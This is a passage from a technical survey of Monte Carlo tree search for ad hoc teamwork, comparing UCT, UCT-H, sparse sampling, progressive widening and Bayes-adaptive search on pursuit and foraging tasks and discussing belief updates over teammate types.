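The experiments in the 2006 paper fit this distinction. Some used artificial games with deterministic moves, in which a count at the end decided the winner, as in Go. With B moves per position and a depth of D, the number of rollouts needed to find the correct move grew roughly as B^(D/2). For eight moves and a depth of eight, B^(D/2) is 4,096, compared with almost 17 million possible sequences of moves.

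In another experiment, which did involve chance, a sailing boat had to cross a grid of up to 40×40 cells in changing wind. UCT needed fewer simulated steps than two other planners to reach the same accuracy. However, the sailor's choice of direction determines the boat's next cell and only the wind is random, so few different states can follow each action. This makes the task more like pursuit with one fairly predictable teammate than pursuit with a large team.

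In 2016, Barrett and colleagues supported their argument with a second analogy, to large problems in which the agent cannot observe the whole state. This is a closer match, since the results of actions there can be uncertain. But POMCP, the planner that succeeded on these problems, groups states that share a history instead of giving each state its own node, so its success does not show that ordinary UCT can succeed on them.

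In the 2016 article, Barrett and colleagues also write that the uncertain results of actions in simulated robot football lead to a much higher branching factor, which, together with the continuous state space, makes it harder to search for a good policy. They therefore used learned policies for football but kept UCT for pursuit, where they describe actions as nearly deterministic because only collisions involve chance. That description fits the movement rules but leaves out teammates who choose their moves at random.

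### UCT against value iteration in pursuit

In 2011, Barrett and colleagues compared UCT with value iteration on a 5×5 grid, giving both exact models of their teammates. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs from random starting positions, with each ad hoc agent facing the same starting positions, prey moves and collision orders. They also tested a baseline agent that copied its teammates' behaviour.

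The table gives the average number of steps to capture. Teammate-aware predators give up cells beside the prey to partners farther away. They and the greedy predators are deterministic, and the other two types, described above, are random.

| Teammates | Value iteration | UCT | Copying the teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.19 | 5.50 | 7.74 |
| Teammate-aware | 5.66 | 5.92 | 7.41 |
| Random, longer paths | 7.63 | 7.84 | 12.88 |
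| Random, tightening circle | 5.82 | 6.07 | 9.19 |

(One sentence in the paper misprints value iteration's 5.66 as 5.92, but the correct figure appears twice elsewhere.)

UCT took 3 to 6 per cent longer than the optimal plan, a statistically significant difference for every teammate type except the teammate-aware predators. The difference was no larger with random teammates than with deterministic ones, so branching over more successor states did little to worsen UCT's results here.

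Barrett and colleagues repeated the test for the 2016 article, counting captures in 500 steps and moving the prey to a new random place after each capture. With greedy teammates, value iteration averaged 92.82 captures and UCT averaged 91.68. With teammate-aware teammates, the averages were 81.04 and 80.45. In both cases, UCT made only about 1 per cent fewer captures than value iteration.

UCT's main advantage was speed. A whole episode took less than a minute in 2011 and less than 10 seconds in 2016, compared with 12 hours for value iteration. Value iteration has to run only once for each set of teammates, so it might still be the better choice for playing thousands of episodes with the same team on a 5×5 grid. On a 10×10 grid, with its 100⁵ (ten billion) possible arrangements, Barrett and colleagues could no longer run value iteration.

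UCT still worked on a 20×20 grid. With random teammates that sometimes take longer paths, the team caught the prey in 24.00 steps on average when the ad hoc agent used UCT and 78.48 when it copied its teammates. With circle-tightening teammates, the figures were 24.39 and 173.46. These gains are large, but copying is a weak baseline on a big grid, where the circle-tightening predators are very slow. Without value iteration, there was no way to measure how far UCT fell short of the best possible result.

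All of these tests used four predators. A larger grid has far more states, but three teammates still have at most 125 joint responses to each move. The results are therefore good evidence that UCT can handle a very large number of states, but they do not test the claim that it can handle many teammates.

### Guarantees and worst cases

With fixed teammate models, the convergence theorem of Kocsis and Szepesvári applies to the ad hoc agent's search. The error in the expected value of UCT's estimate then shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, where n is the number of rollouts.

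The proof has a gap, however. Shah and Xie (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, trace it to the logarithm in the exploration term, which comes from the theory of slot machines with fixed payouts. They prove the intended result for a version that replaces the logarithm with a polynomial term, a power of the number of visits. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) explains that this work first covered only tasks in which actions have deterministic results, and that Cömer and colleagues extended it to uncertain results in 2025. Ad hoc agents with random teammates need the extended version. The repaired theory still doesn't cover the pursuit planner, which used the original logarithm.

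Coquelin and Munos used a task with two actions and at most D steps to show how slow UCT can be. At each step, the agent can stop and collect a reward or continue without one. With D = 10, stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.9, stopping at the second gives 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. An agent that continues all ten times receives 1.

The best plan is to continue every time, but the rewards for stopping get worse at each step. UCT therefore stops at once in most rollouts and goes deeper only when the exploration term becomes large enough. The delays compound from level to level. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and confirmed its conclusion. If the search has to visit a node m times before it first finds the reward of 1, it has to visit the node above at least exp(m/2D²) times.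 Over many levels, the required number of visits becomes an exponential of an exponential of an exponential, and so on.

A polynomial exploration term helps, but the search can still take far longer than breadth-first search, which works through the tree level by level. Orseau and Munos calculate that a version using the square root of the number of visits instead of the logarithm takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ rollouts on a task with D = 25. Breadth-first search would need about 34 million steps.

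These results are about depth and misleading rewards. The task has one agent and no chance events, so they don't show that teammates in particular make UCT slow. They also don't predict typical performance well. Orseau and Munos prove a similar result for AlphaGo's selection rule, with more than 10²⁰⁰ rollouts for D = 20, yet AlphaGo plays Go extremely well. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) similarly argues that worst-case analysis does not explain why UCT succeeds in Go with the limited number of rollouts available during a game.

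In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue from theory and experiments that other forms of Monte Carlo tree search are likely to work better than UCT when an agent plans one move at a time, as ad hoc agents do.

### Sparse sampling

Successor branching need not make planning harder as the team grows, as an older method shows. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) describes a planner that builds a tree of fixed width. From the current state, the planner tries each of its k actions C times in the simulator and stores the resulting states. It repeats this from each stored state, down to a depth of H steps. It then works back up the tree, averaging over the C samples for each action and taking the best action at each state.

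The running time is at most proportional to (kC)ᴴ. This bound does not include the number of states, and C does not depend on how many next states are possible. The planner needs only the average value of the next states, which a small sample can estimate well. This holds even though C responses leave out nearly all of the ten million possibilities for ten teammates, and so may represent their behaviour very poorly. For the same reason, 185 rollouts were enough for a fixed plan. Unlike those rollouts, sparse sampling also finds good later moves, because it tries every action from each state it has stored.

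The amount of computation depends heavily on the horizon. With five actions and ten samples of each, a tree three steps deep has 125,000 paths, and a tree five steps deep has more than 300 million. Kearns and colleagues show that no method can avoid exponential growth with the horizon unless the task has special structure.

Meeting their formal guarantee also takes far too much computation to be practical. For a discount factor of 0.95, rewards of at most 1 per step and an error of at most 0.1, their formulas require a depth of about 250 steps and more than 10¹⁵ samples per action at every node. The theorem shows that the amount of computation need not depend on team size, but it does not give a usable planner for foraging or pursuit.

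*On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) describes a related method, adaptive sampling, which uses upper confidence bounds to divide a fixed number of samples among the actions at each node. Its running time is also exponential in the horizon and independent of the number of states. Kocsis and Szepesvári expected UCT to do significantly better than this method only if many states near the root recur during the search. With a large team of unpredictable teammates, few states recur, because UCT draws a new joint response in every rollout and usually creates a new node for it. Sparse sampling avoids this by storing a limited number of responses and searching each of them thoroughly.

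## Ways to keep the tree small

In 2018, Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues went further than sparse sampling with UCT-H, a history-based version of UCT. Its tree records only the ad hoc agent's own actions, not its teammates' responses, so extra teammates add no nodes.

### One node per action sequence

In UCT-H, a node stands for a sequence of the ad hoc agent's actions since the root, such as "east, east, load", rather than for a state as in ordinary UCT. All states reachable by that sequence share one node and one table of action values.

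Each rollout starts from the real current state. As in UCT, the selection rule picks an action from the root's table, say "east", and the simulator returns a next state. The search then moves to the node for "east", whatever that next state is. There the selection rule picks the next action from the node's table without using the state, and the simulator applies that action to the state this rollout has reached. The simulated teammates still react to that state. At the end, the return updates every table along the path.

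The paper illustrates the saving with two actions that each have two possible outcomes. One level below the root, UCT has four nodes and UCT-H has two. Including the root, the totals are five and three. They grow to 21 and 7 with a second level, and to 85 and 15 with a third. In UCT-H, an agent with five actions has five nodes on the first level and 25 on the second, regardless of the number of teammates.

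With a fixed number of rollouts, a smaller tree gives each node more visits. If 100 rollouts are spread evenly over five actions at each level, each first-level node gets 20 visits and each second-level node gets four. With ten erratic teammates, ordinary UCT would seldom visit any node below the root more than once.

Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues compared UCT and UCT-H in level-based foraging on a 20×20 grid. Both planners used 100 rollouts per move and a horizon of 100 steps. Some teammates chose items to walk to, and others followed another agent to help it. The researchers measured how many steps the team took to collect every item, averaged over 15 runs per setting on random layouts. UCT-H took about 35 per cent fewer steps than UCT with two teammates and about 65 per cent fewer with ten.

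Computing time per move did not differ significantly. Memory use was similar up to eight teammates, after which UCT's rose steeply while UCT-H's stayed roughly flat. The paper describes UCT's growth as exponential, but it cannot stay exponential on a fixed budget, because 100 rollouts of 100 steps can add at most 10,000 nodes to a tree.

Fifteen runs is a small sample, and the paper counts a difference as significant at p < 0.1, a threshold that chance alone would pass in one comparison out of ten. The results also combine two methods of estimating the teammates' hidden parameters, and with one of them the advantage of UCT-H was not significant for two, three, five or seven teammates. UCT-H had the better average at every team size with both methods, so its advantage is probably real, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. The rollout budget also favoured UCT-H, because more rollouts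 would have let UCT revisit more of its nodes. Albrecht and Stone had given UCT 300 to 500 rollouts in the same domain.

### What a fixed sequence misses

A plan is open-loop if it fixes the actions in advance, and closed-loop if later actions may depend on what happens. UCT-H searches for open-loop plans. It borrows history nodes from POMCP, a planner for partly hidden states, but POMCP's histories include the agent's observations, so *Adaptive Thompson Sampling Stacks for Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning* (2019) classes POMCP as closed-loop.

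The difference matters when the agent has to respond to a teammate. Suppose a forager stands between two items. On the first step its teammate goes left or right with equal probability, and on the second step the forager must go the same way for the team to earn a reward of 1. Ordinary UCT creates one node for each of the teammate's moves, learns to go left in one and right in the other, and values the forager's position at 1. UCT-H has a single node for both cases. Each direction succeeds in half of the rollouts that try it, so the position appears to be worth 0.5 no matter how many rollouts are run.

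In practice the agent waits for one step, sees where the teammate went and searches again from the new state, rather than carrying out the whole sequence. The root now includes the teammate's move, so the new search finds the matching direction immediately. The forager earns the full reward of 1, even though its first search predicted 0.5.

Replanning cannot undo a wrong first move. Suppose the forager could instead walk away on the first step and collect alone a small item worth 0.6. UCT-H compares 0.6 with 0.5 and walks away, giving up 0.4. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, has an example with the same structure. The four possible sequences of two actions have expected values of 15, 15, 20 and 20, so an open-loop planner chooses a sequence worth 20. An agent that starts with an apparently worse action and then reacts to the result is guaranteed 30.

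With enough rollouts, open-loop search can undervalue a first move but never overvalue it, because an agent that can react to what it sees can also follow a fixed plan. The agent chooses the wrong move only when the search undervalues the best move by more than that move's lead over the next best. In a team, the search is most likely to undervalue moves that keep several options open until a teammate commits to one.

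*Progressive Abstraction Refinement for Sparse Sampling* (Hostetler, Fern and Dietterich, 2015) describes a small task that shows both a strength and a weakness of open-loop search. At each step, an agent can save, borrow or invest. Saving pays 1. Borrowing pays 2 immediately but costs 3 four steps later. Investing pays nothing at first but lets the agent sell at any time in the next four steps, at a price that changes randomly between −4 and 4. A closed-loop search with few rollouts spreads them over so many price histories that it may miss the cost of the loan. Open-loop search has a much smaller tree, so it is more likely to find that cost. But it cannot plan to wait for a good price, so it values a sale at the average price of zero and never invests, even though investing is nearly always the best action. Replanning does not fix this, because the agent never has an investment to sell.

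How much the agent loses by ignoring later observations depends on the task. *Open Loop Execution of Tree-Search Algorithms* (Lecarpentier, Infantes and colleagues, 2018) uses the same tree structure as UCT-H on a track of five cells with a reward at each end, where moves sometimes went the wrong way. Replanning at every step reached the goal sooner than continuing with the old tree. The agent started in the middle, where both directions were equally good, so it lost nothing by ignoring later observations when it chose its first move. In *Open-Loop Planning in Large-Scale Stochastic Domains*, Weinstein and Littman (2013) also report that an open-loop planner that replans made near-optimal decisions in a small task and produced effective walking in simulated humanoids.

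In the largest comparison, however, open-loop search did worse. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) tested search algorithms on eight two-player games of chance, including backgammon, with 14,400 matches per algorithm against a common opponent. Scores ranged from −100 (every match lost) to 100 (every match won). At ten seconds per move, tree search with a learned evaluation of positions averaged −7.2, and the open-loop version with the same evaluation averaged −19.3. At one second per move, where a smaller tree should help more, tree search averaged −11.1 and the open-loop version −24.5.

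In backgammon, the dice determine which moves are legal, so a sequence of moves fixed before the roll is of little use. Foragers spend much of their time walking towards distant items, and the right direction seldom depends on a teammate's last step. That may be why UCT-H did so well in foraging. UCT-H would be riskier in a task where the agent must constantly adjust to its teammates.

### Storing a limited number of successors

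Progressive widening lets the plan react to teammates but limits how many of their responses the tree can hold. Sokota, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search With Iteratively Refining State Abstractions*, give the rule in its usual form. When the search selects an action that it has already tried N times, it may add a new successor only if the number already stored is below

k · N^α

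Here k is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1. If the rule forbids a new successor, the search picks a stored one at random and continues from it.

In the earlier example of a risky action, 300 rollouts gave each successor an average of only 2.4 visits. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, the tree would hold at most 18 successors, with about 17 visits each. Seventeen visits are enough to try all five replies and then mostly repeat the best one.

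Like sparse sampling, the method assumes that a small sample of responses is representative of the rest. The constants k and α set how much the planner relies on this assumption. When k = 1, setting α = 0 makes the planner keep only the first response it draws and treat it as certain, while setting α = 1 turns the method into ordinary tree search.

Rémi Coulom introduced widening in 2007 to limit the number of actions considered. According to *Gaussian Process Aggregation for Root-Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search with Continuous Actions* (2025), this is not enough when actions have random results, so Couëtoux and colleagues extended it to successor states as "double progressive widening". *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) describes the extreme case, where states are continuous. The simulator then never returns the same state twice,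 so an ordinary search tree never grows past its first layer of states. A large, erratic team on a grid causes nearly the same problem. An ad hoc agent with five moves needs only the part of the method that limits successor states.

Sokota and colleagues object that the rule treats all randomness alike. Whether the teammate beside an item decides to load may determine the forager's next move, while where a teammate across the grid wanders may not matter at all, yet widening gives both the same share of the stored successors.

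Abstraction refining, an alternative to progressive widening, draws a new state every time and looks for the most similar one already stored. If the two are close enough, the search continues from the stored state. Otherwise, it adds the new one. The more often the search has used a stored state, the more similar a new state must be to match it. In tasks where only some of the randomness mattered, this could beat progressive widening with the same number of simulations. However, it does more work per simulation and needs a distance measure that reflects which differences matter. On a foraging grid, a difference of one cell can decide whether a teammate can help load an item, so simply comparing positions could merge states that call for different actions.

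### Grouping equivalent states

Other planners try to identify equivalent states during the search and pool their statistics. In OGA-UCT, a leading method of this kind, two actions are equivalent if they give the same reward and lead to the same groups of next states with the same probabilities. Two states are equivalent if every action in one has an equivalent in the other.

Random teammates make these conditions hard to meet. Schmöcker, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Discovering State Equivalences in UCT Search Trees By Action Pruning*, found that OGA-UCT groups almost no states in tasks with much randomness or many actions, even when symmetry guarantees that equivalent states exist. Their version, IPA-UCT, ignores actions the search has nearly ruled out. Two states then need matches only for actions whose upper confidence bound is at least as high as the best average return in the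 same state. IPA-UCT finds many more groups, some of them wrong, and outperformed OGA-UCT across a wide range of tasks and budgets.

UCT-H is the extreme case of state grouping. Hostetler and colleagues point out that grouping all the states reached by the same actions amounts to searching for the best open-loop plan, while giving every state its own group is ordinary search. In their experience, the coarsest grouping often does much better on a moderate budget but then stops improving. Their planner, PARSS, therefore starts with the coarsest grouping and splits groups as it collects more samples. In the matching example, it would start with a value of 0.5 and reach 1 after separating the states where the teammate went left from those where it went right. With enough time, PARSS gives the same answer as sparse sampling without grouping.

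*Time-critical and confidence-based abstraction dropping methods* (2025) uses a related idea and drops the groups partway through the search. With either method, the planner benefits from pooled data early in the search without keeping an error that more rollouts cannot remove.

### Learned action priors

A neural network can also suggest which actions deserve attention. AlphaZero and its successor MuZero use the PUCT rule, which selects the action with the largest value of

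Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · sqrt(N(s)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(a | s) is the network's prior, the probability it gives to action a before the search has tried anything in state s. The other symbols mean the same as in UCT. The search gives a large exploration bonus to actions with a high prior and may take a long time to first try those with a low prior.

Suppose a forager stands next to an item and the network gives "load" a prior of 0.6 and each of the four moves a prior of 0.1. Let c be 1 and let untried actions start with a value of zero. If loading returns 0.8 on average, the search loads 76 times before it tries any other action, whereas UCT would try all five actions in its first five visits.

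Priors reduce decision branching, which is already small for an agent with five actions, but not the number of successors. They help an ad hoc agent mainly by reducing the number of visits each successor needs. In the risky-action example, a network that gave the right reply a high prior in an unfamiliar state would let the search collect the reward on its first visit to a node. This assumes the network was trained on similar tasks with similar teammates. If the network gives the right reply a prior near zero, a search with a few hundred rollouts may never try it.

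A network can also estimate the value of a new state directly, replacing the random play at the end of a rollout. This matters most when the tree is shallow. In the games that Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested, ordinary tree search at ten seconds per move averaged −55.7 without a learned evaluation and −7.2 with one. That gap is four times the gap between the open-loop and closed-loop versions. Each evaluation function took ten days to train.

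### Planners that control every agent

Some planners, such as a central computer that directs a fleet of drones, control the whole team. They choose the joint action, so decision branching grows exponentially with the number of agents. Researchers have dealt with this by assuming that the value of a joint action can be split into smaller parts.

Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs*, start from a coordination graph, which links two agents if the value of one's action depends on what the other does. At each state, their planner stores a value for every action of every agent, and a value for every pair of actions of two linked agents. The estimated value of a joint action is the sum of these terms:

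Q(a₁, …, aₙ) = Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The first sum runs over all agents and the second over all links. In the largest test, 48 drones had ten actions each, which makes 10⁴⁸ joint actions. Each drone averaged about 12 links, so the planner needed fewer than 30,000 values per state.

It still has to find the joint action with the highest sum. An earlier method eliminates the agents one at a time, which is exact but can take exponential time on a densely linked graph and gives no answer if interrupted. Choudhury and colleagues use Max-Plus, in which linked agents exchange messages. For each action that agent j might take, agent i sends the highest value it could contribute:

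μᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max [ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σ μₖᵢ(aᵢ) ]

The maximum is over agent i's own actions, and the sum adds the messages from its other neighbours k, so information travels across the graph link by link. After several rounds, each agent takes the action with the highest total of its own value and its incoming messages. During the search, the planner adds an exploration bonus to this total. The messages are guaranteed to converge only if the graph has no loops, but they often work well on graphs with loops too.

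In one test, each agent in a computer network decided whether to reboot its machine. Ordinary tree search over joint actions ran out of memory with more than eight machines. The two factored planners, Max-Plus and the exact method, earned similar rewards, but with 32 machines in a ring, Max-Plus took about 16 seconds per decision and the exact method about 35. In the other test, drones had to reach their landing areas without colliding, and the coordination graph changed as they moved. With eight drones, Max-Plus took about 1 second and the exact method 40. Only Max-Plus could handle 48 drones. Both tests relied on a coordination graph that an expert had defined in advance.

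*MALinZero* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2025) needs no graph but makes a stronger assumption, modeling the return of a joint action as a sum of one term per agent, with no terms for pairs. Eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million joint actions, but the model has only 80 numbers to estimate. The planner fits these numbers to the observed returns, much as in linear regression. It then picks the joint action with the highest predicted return plus an uncertainty bonus, which is large for joint actions that differ from those already tried. Every rollout provides information about all joint actions that share one of its individual actions, so the planner can evaluate combinations it has never simulated.

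Tang and colleagues' MALinZero combines this rule with learned networks in the style of MuZero. In simple payoff games with two to eight agents, it had the highest average in all 16 settings, beating the next best method by at most about 5 per cent. The gains were larger in combat scenarios from the video game *StarCraft II*. On three standard maps, MALinZero won over 95 per cent of battles and needed 50 to 70 per cent fewer training steps than the closest competing method to reach the same win rate. On three harder maps, it roughly doubled the other methods' win rates. Each of these results comes from three training runs.

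Whether a sum of separate terms is good enough depends on how the agents' actions interact. If two foragers earn 1 only when both load, the best-fitting sum is 0.75 when both load, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. These values are inaccurate, but they still rank the best joint action first. If two agents earn 1 for going the same way and 0 otherwise, the best-fitting sum is 0.5 for every combination, so it cannot distinguish good combinations from bad ones. The pair terms in Choudhury and colleagues' planner can represent this case exactly if the graph links the two agents. MALinZero reduces the problem by penalising underestimates of good joint actions more heavily, but no choice of weights lets a sum of separate terms represent a matching task.

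An ad hoc agent cannot control its teammates, so a faster way to choose their actions does not help it. Wu and colleagues showed in a box-pushing test how harmful it is to plan as if the agent had that control.

The idea that most agents affect only a few others is more useful, since it can reduce successor branching. If only two of ten teammates are close enough to influence the agent's next few moves, the tree could distinguish states by those two teammates alone. That leaves 25 joint responses instead of almost ten million, although the simulator still has to move all ten teammates. The designer would have to decide which teammates count as close, just as Choudhury and colleagues needed an expert to draw the graph.

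The agent could also keep one node per action sequence, as in UCT-H, but store a value for each pairing of its own next action with a teammate's last action. With ten teammates and five actions per agent, each node would store 250 values, and the agent could solve the matching example without a separate node for every response. We don't know how well this would work with strangers, because every agent in the experiments with factored values and MALinZero followed the planner's instructions.

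## Planning when the teammates' types are uncertain

The planners described so far had one model for each teammate. An agent that joins strangers usually has several candidate models, or types, for each teammate and does not know which one fits. It therefore keeps a belief, a probability for each type, and updates it after every action it observes. The search has to plan for all of these types at once.

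### Updating the belief

Suppose a forager's teammate is either a collector, which heads for the nearest item, or a follower, which stays close to other agents. The nearest item lies to the east. In this position, a collector moves east with probability 0.8 and a follower with probability 0.3. The forager initially assigns each type a probability of 0.5.

The teammate moves east. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's probability by the probability that the type gave to this action, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

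P(type | action) = P(action | type) · P(type) / P(action)

The products are 0.40 for the collector and 0.15 for the follower, so the collector's new probability is 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. If the teammate moves east again under the same conditions, that probability rises to 0.88.

*An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) gives a formula for a type's probability after a whole history of actions. The formula multiplies the type's starting probability by the probability the type assigned to each action so far, then rescales the result so that the probabilities of all types sum to one. If the type assigned zero probability to any of those actions, the whole product is zero.

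### Impossible actions and polynomial weights

After the teammate moves east ten times, the probability that it is a collector is above 99.99 per cent. Suppose it then steps west, which a follower does with probability 0.2 and a collector never does. The probability that it is a collector drops to zero, and no later action can raise it.

Ruling out a type after one contradictory move is an advantage if the models are exact. In the 2011 pursuit study by Barrett and colleagues, the agent could discard a deterministic type as soon as a teammate made a move the type did not predict. If a move contradicted every type, the agent kept its previous belief. With approximate models, however, one odd move can remove the best model and leave a poor one that predicts almost at random.

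For their 2016 article, Barrett and colleagues therefore replaced Bayes' rule with the polynomial weights update:

loss = 1 − P(action | type)

new weight = (1 − η · loss) · old weight

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. The constant η is at most 0.5, so an action that has zero probability under a type reduces that type's weight by at most half before rescaling. With η = 0.5, ten moves east raise the collector type's weight to 96.3 per cent, and the step west lowers it only to 95.6 per cent.

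The drawback of polynomial weights is slower learning. If the teammate keeps moving east, Bayes' rule takes five observations to raise the collector's probability above 99 per cent, while polynomial weights take fifteen. Barrett and colleagues preferred the slower update because they expected their models to be imperfect. They cite theoretical work showing that it is close to optimal even if an adversary chooses the observations, and it also did better than Bayes' rule in their own informal tests.

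They also write that the update is guaranteed to find the true type if it is among the candidates. This guarantee can fail when teammates act randomly. Suppose a teammate goes east with probability 0.7 and north with probability 0.3, and the candidates are the correct model and one that always predicts east. With η = 0.5, each move east multiplies the correct model's weight by 0.85 and the wrong model's by 1. Each move north multiplies them by 0.65 and 0.5, respectively. After 70 moves east and 30 north, the wrong model has about 33 times the weight of the correct one. Bayes' rule would have eliminated the wrong model at the first move north.

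Another remedy keeps Bayes' rule but gives every type a small chance of moving at random. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin) sets this chance at 0.0007 on its smallest map. If the collector's model spread that chance evenly over five actions, the step west would divide the odds of the collector type over the follower type by about 1,400, and eight more moves east would restore them.

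### One type per rollout

At the start of each rollout, the planner samples a type for each teammate from its belief. The simulated teammate follows that type until the rollout ends. If the collector type has a probability of 0.88, the simulated teammate is a collector in about 88 of 100 rollouts.

Barrett and colleagues draw a teammate's type once per rollout, because redrawing it at every step can lead to states that no model predicts. Suppose a teammate is equally likely to be heading for an item four cells to the west or one four cells to the east. With a single draw, it reaches each item in half of the rollouts. If the planner redraws the type at every step, the teammate walks four steps in the same direction in only one rollout out of eight. In the other seven it reverses direction at least once, which neither type would do.

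Redrawing causes this problem only if the belief stays the same during the rollout. If the planner also updated the belief after each simulated action, the first step west would rule out the eastern type, and every later draw would give the western one. The simulated behaviour would then have the same probabilities as with a single draw, but the updates would take extra computation. With ten teammates and four types, each belief update would evaluate 40 models, while simulating the teammates' moves takes only ten.

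### What pooled values leave out

The planner can pool the results of rollouts with different teammate types in one table of values, or keep a separate table for each type. Barrett and colleagues considered separate tables ideal but pooled the results because separate tables would need many more rollouts. With 64 possible teams and 300 rollouts, each table would receive fewer than five rollouts on average, too few to try all five actions even once.

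Pooling by state preserves any information that the state contains. If a teammate has walked west, most rollouts that reach this state contain a teammate of a type that goes west, and the pooled values reflect that. But the simulated agent cannot use evidence about a teammate's type that the state does not record.

For example, suppose a forager can collect a small item alone for a reward of 0.6, or first spend a step watching its teammate, who stands beside a large item. The teammate is either a helper, who tries to load the large item and fails because it is not strong enough alone, or a wanderer, who tries to walk through the item and bumps into it. The forager can see which action the teammate attempts, although both leave the state unchanged. After watching, the forager can join the teammate at the large item, which yields 1 with a helper and nothing with a wanderer, or take the small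 item, which is now worth 0.5 because of the delay.

If the types are equally likely, watching is worth 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5. A planner that pools by state has only one node for the next step, where joining the teammate and taking the small item both average 0.5, so watching appears to be worth 0.5. The forager therefore takes the small item at once and gives up 0.15. Replanning after every real step does not help, because the forager never chooses to watch.

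Keeping a separate table for each type causes the opposite error. The planner finds the best action values for each type, then averages them with the belief as weights. This method, known as QMDP, assumes that the agent will know its teammate's type from the next step on, so it would value watching at 0.75 even if helpers and wanderers behaved identically during that step. Barrett and colleagues used this kind of averaging in 2011 for value iteration with unknown teammates, and noted that it was not guaranteed to be correct.

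| How the planner stores values | Value of watching if it reveals the type | Value of watching if it reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By state | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| By type, then averaged | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| By history | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Only the last row is right in both cases. An agent that pools by state still learns from whatever its teammates happen to do, because it updates its belief after each real step, but it has no reason to seek information.

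### Bayes-adaptive search

Bayes-adaptive search stores values by history. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduces BAMCP, a version for a single agent that does not know how its environment responds to its actions. In ad hoc teamwork, the agent can treat an unknown teammate as the unknown environment.

Each node in BAMCP represents the current state and everything that has happened since the start. In the foraging example, the search would have separate nodes for the teammate trying to load the item and the teammate bumping into it, and could learn a different response for each.

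BAMCP also draws one model at the start of each rollout and never updates the belief inside the tree. It does not need to, because the rollouts that reach a node contain each model approximately in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose the collector and the follower are equally likely, and each is drawn in 50 of 100 rollouts. The teammate moves east in about 40 of the collector rollouts and about 15 of the follower rollouts. Of the 55 rollouts that reach the node for "east", 73 per cent therefore contain a collector, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives.

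For this to work, the search must choose the agent's actions without using the type it drew, as the proof in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes explicit. Otherwise the simulated agent would act on knowledge the real agent lacks. Guez and colleagues prove that, with unlimited rollouts, BAMCP's values come arbitrarily close to those of the Bayes-optimal plan, which is the best possible plan under the starting belief. This plan gathers information exactly when the expected benefit exceeds the reward given up to get it.

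In experiments on four standard test problems, none of which had teammates, BAMCP had the highest average total reward on every problem. Its advantage was large in a maze, where it averaged 965 and the next best method 818, but negligible in a simpler task, where the scores were 388 and 386.

Storing histories makes the tree larger because two routes to the same arrangement of agents end in different nodes, as do two teammate actions with the same result, such as bumping into an occupied cell and staying put. With a large team of unpredictable teammates, few nodes would receive a second visit, so the search might never find the replies that make information valuable. A compromise in Zhu and Lin's framework is to update the belief for the first few simulated steps and then keep it fixed.

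In their experiments, each agent in a grid world has to reach its own goal without colliding with others. The planning agent does not know the others' goals and treats each possible goal as a type, so it faces the same uncertainty as in ad hoc teamwork, although the task is not strictly teamwork. In one case on a 3×3 grid with two agents, a planner that anticipated its own learning reached its goal in 5 steps, while QMDP took 6. A planner that updated its belief only after real steps, and planned as if that belief would never change, took 7.

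An agent can also gain information without leaving its shortest path. In another case, the planning agent's shortest path began with a move down. While it made that move, the other agent took a step that showed it was heading for the lower part of the grid, and the planning agent could then turn left in response. Zhu and Lin call this a probing action.

They chose these cases as illustrations, so the gains may not be typical. Their larger test on an 8×8 grid, with 500 runs against a mixture of mostly goal-directed opponents, suggests that updating the belief after each real step is often enough. A planner that never updated its belief averaged a path length of 6.62, including penalties for collisions. Updating reduced this to 4.76. The shortest paths with nobody else on the grid averaged 4.16, so planning to gather information could have saved at most another 0.6 steps.

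### Many teammates

With K types and n teammates, there are Kⁿ possible combinations of types. Four types give 64 combinations for three teammates and more than a million for ten. If the types are independent, the agent can keep a separate belief about each teammate and needs only n·K probabilities, which is 12 for three teammates and 40 for ten. To simulate a team, it draws each teammate's type from its belief about that teammate, so it never has to list the combinations. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes the independence assumption as prevalent in this field.

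Separate beliefs about each teammate work badly if the agent knows that all its teammates share a type. With four equally likely types and three teammates, independent draws produce an impossible team in 15 of 16 rollouts on average, because the three types don't all match. A single shared belief avoids this and also lets the agent learn the type faster, because each step provides three observations about it.

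A more general solution is to store a probability for every combination of types. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019) proposes an update that does this and can learn any dependence between types, but its time and memory grow as Kⁿ. The same paper constructs a case with correlated types in which a belief that treats the types as independent converges to an incorrect probability of 0.25 for every combination.

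### The 2011 tests with unknown teammates

Barrett and colleagues tested both kinds of uncertainty in the pursuit domain. In the first test, the agent knew that all three teammates shared one of the four hand-written types, but not which one. It started with equal probabilities for the four types, updated them with Bayes' rule and drew types from this belief during the search.

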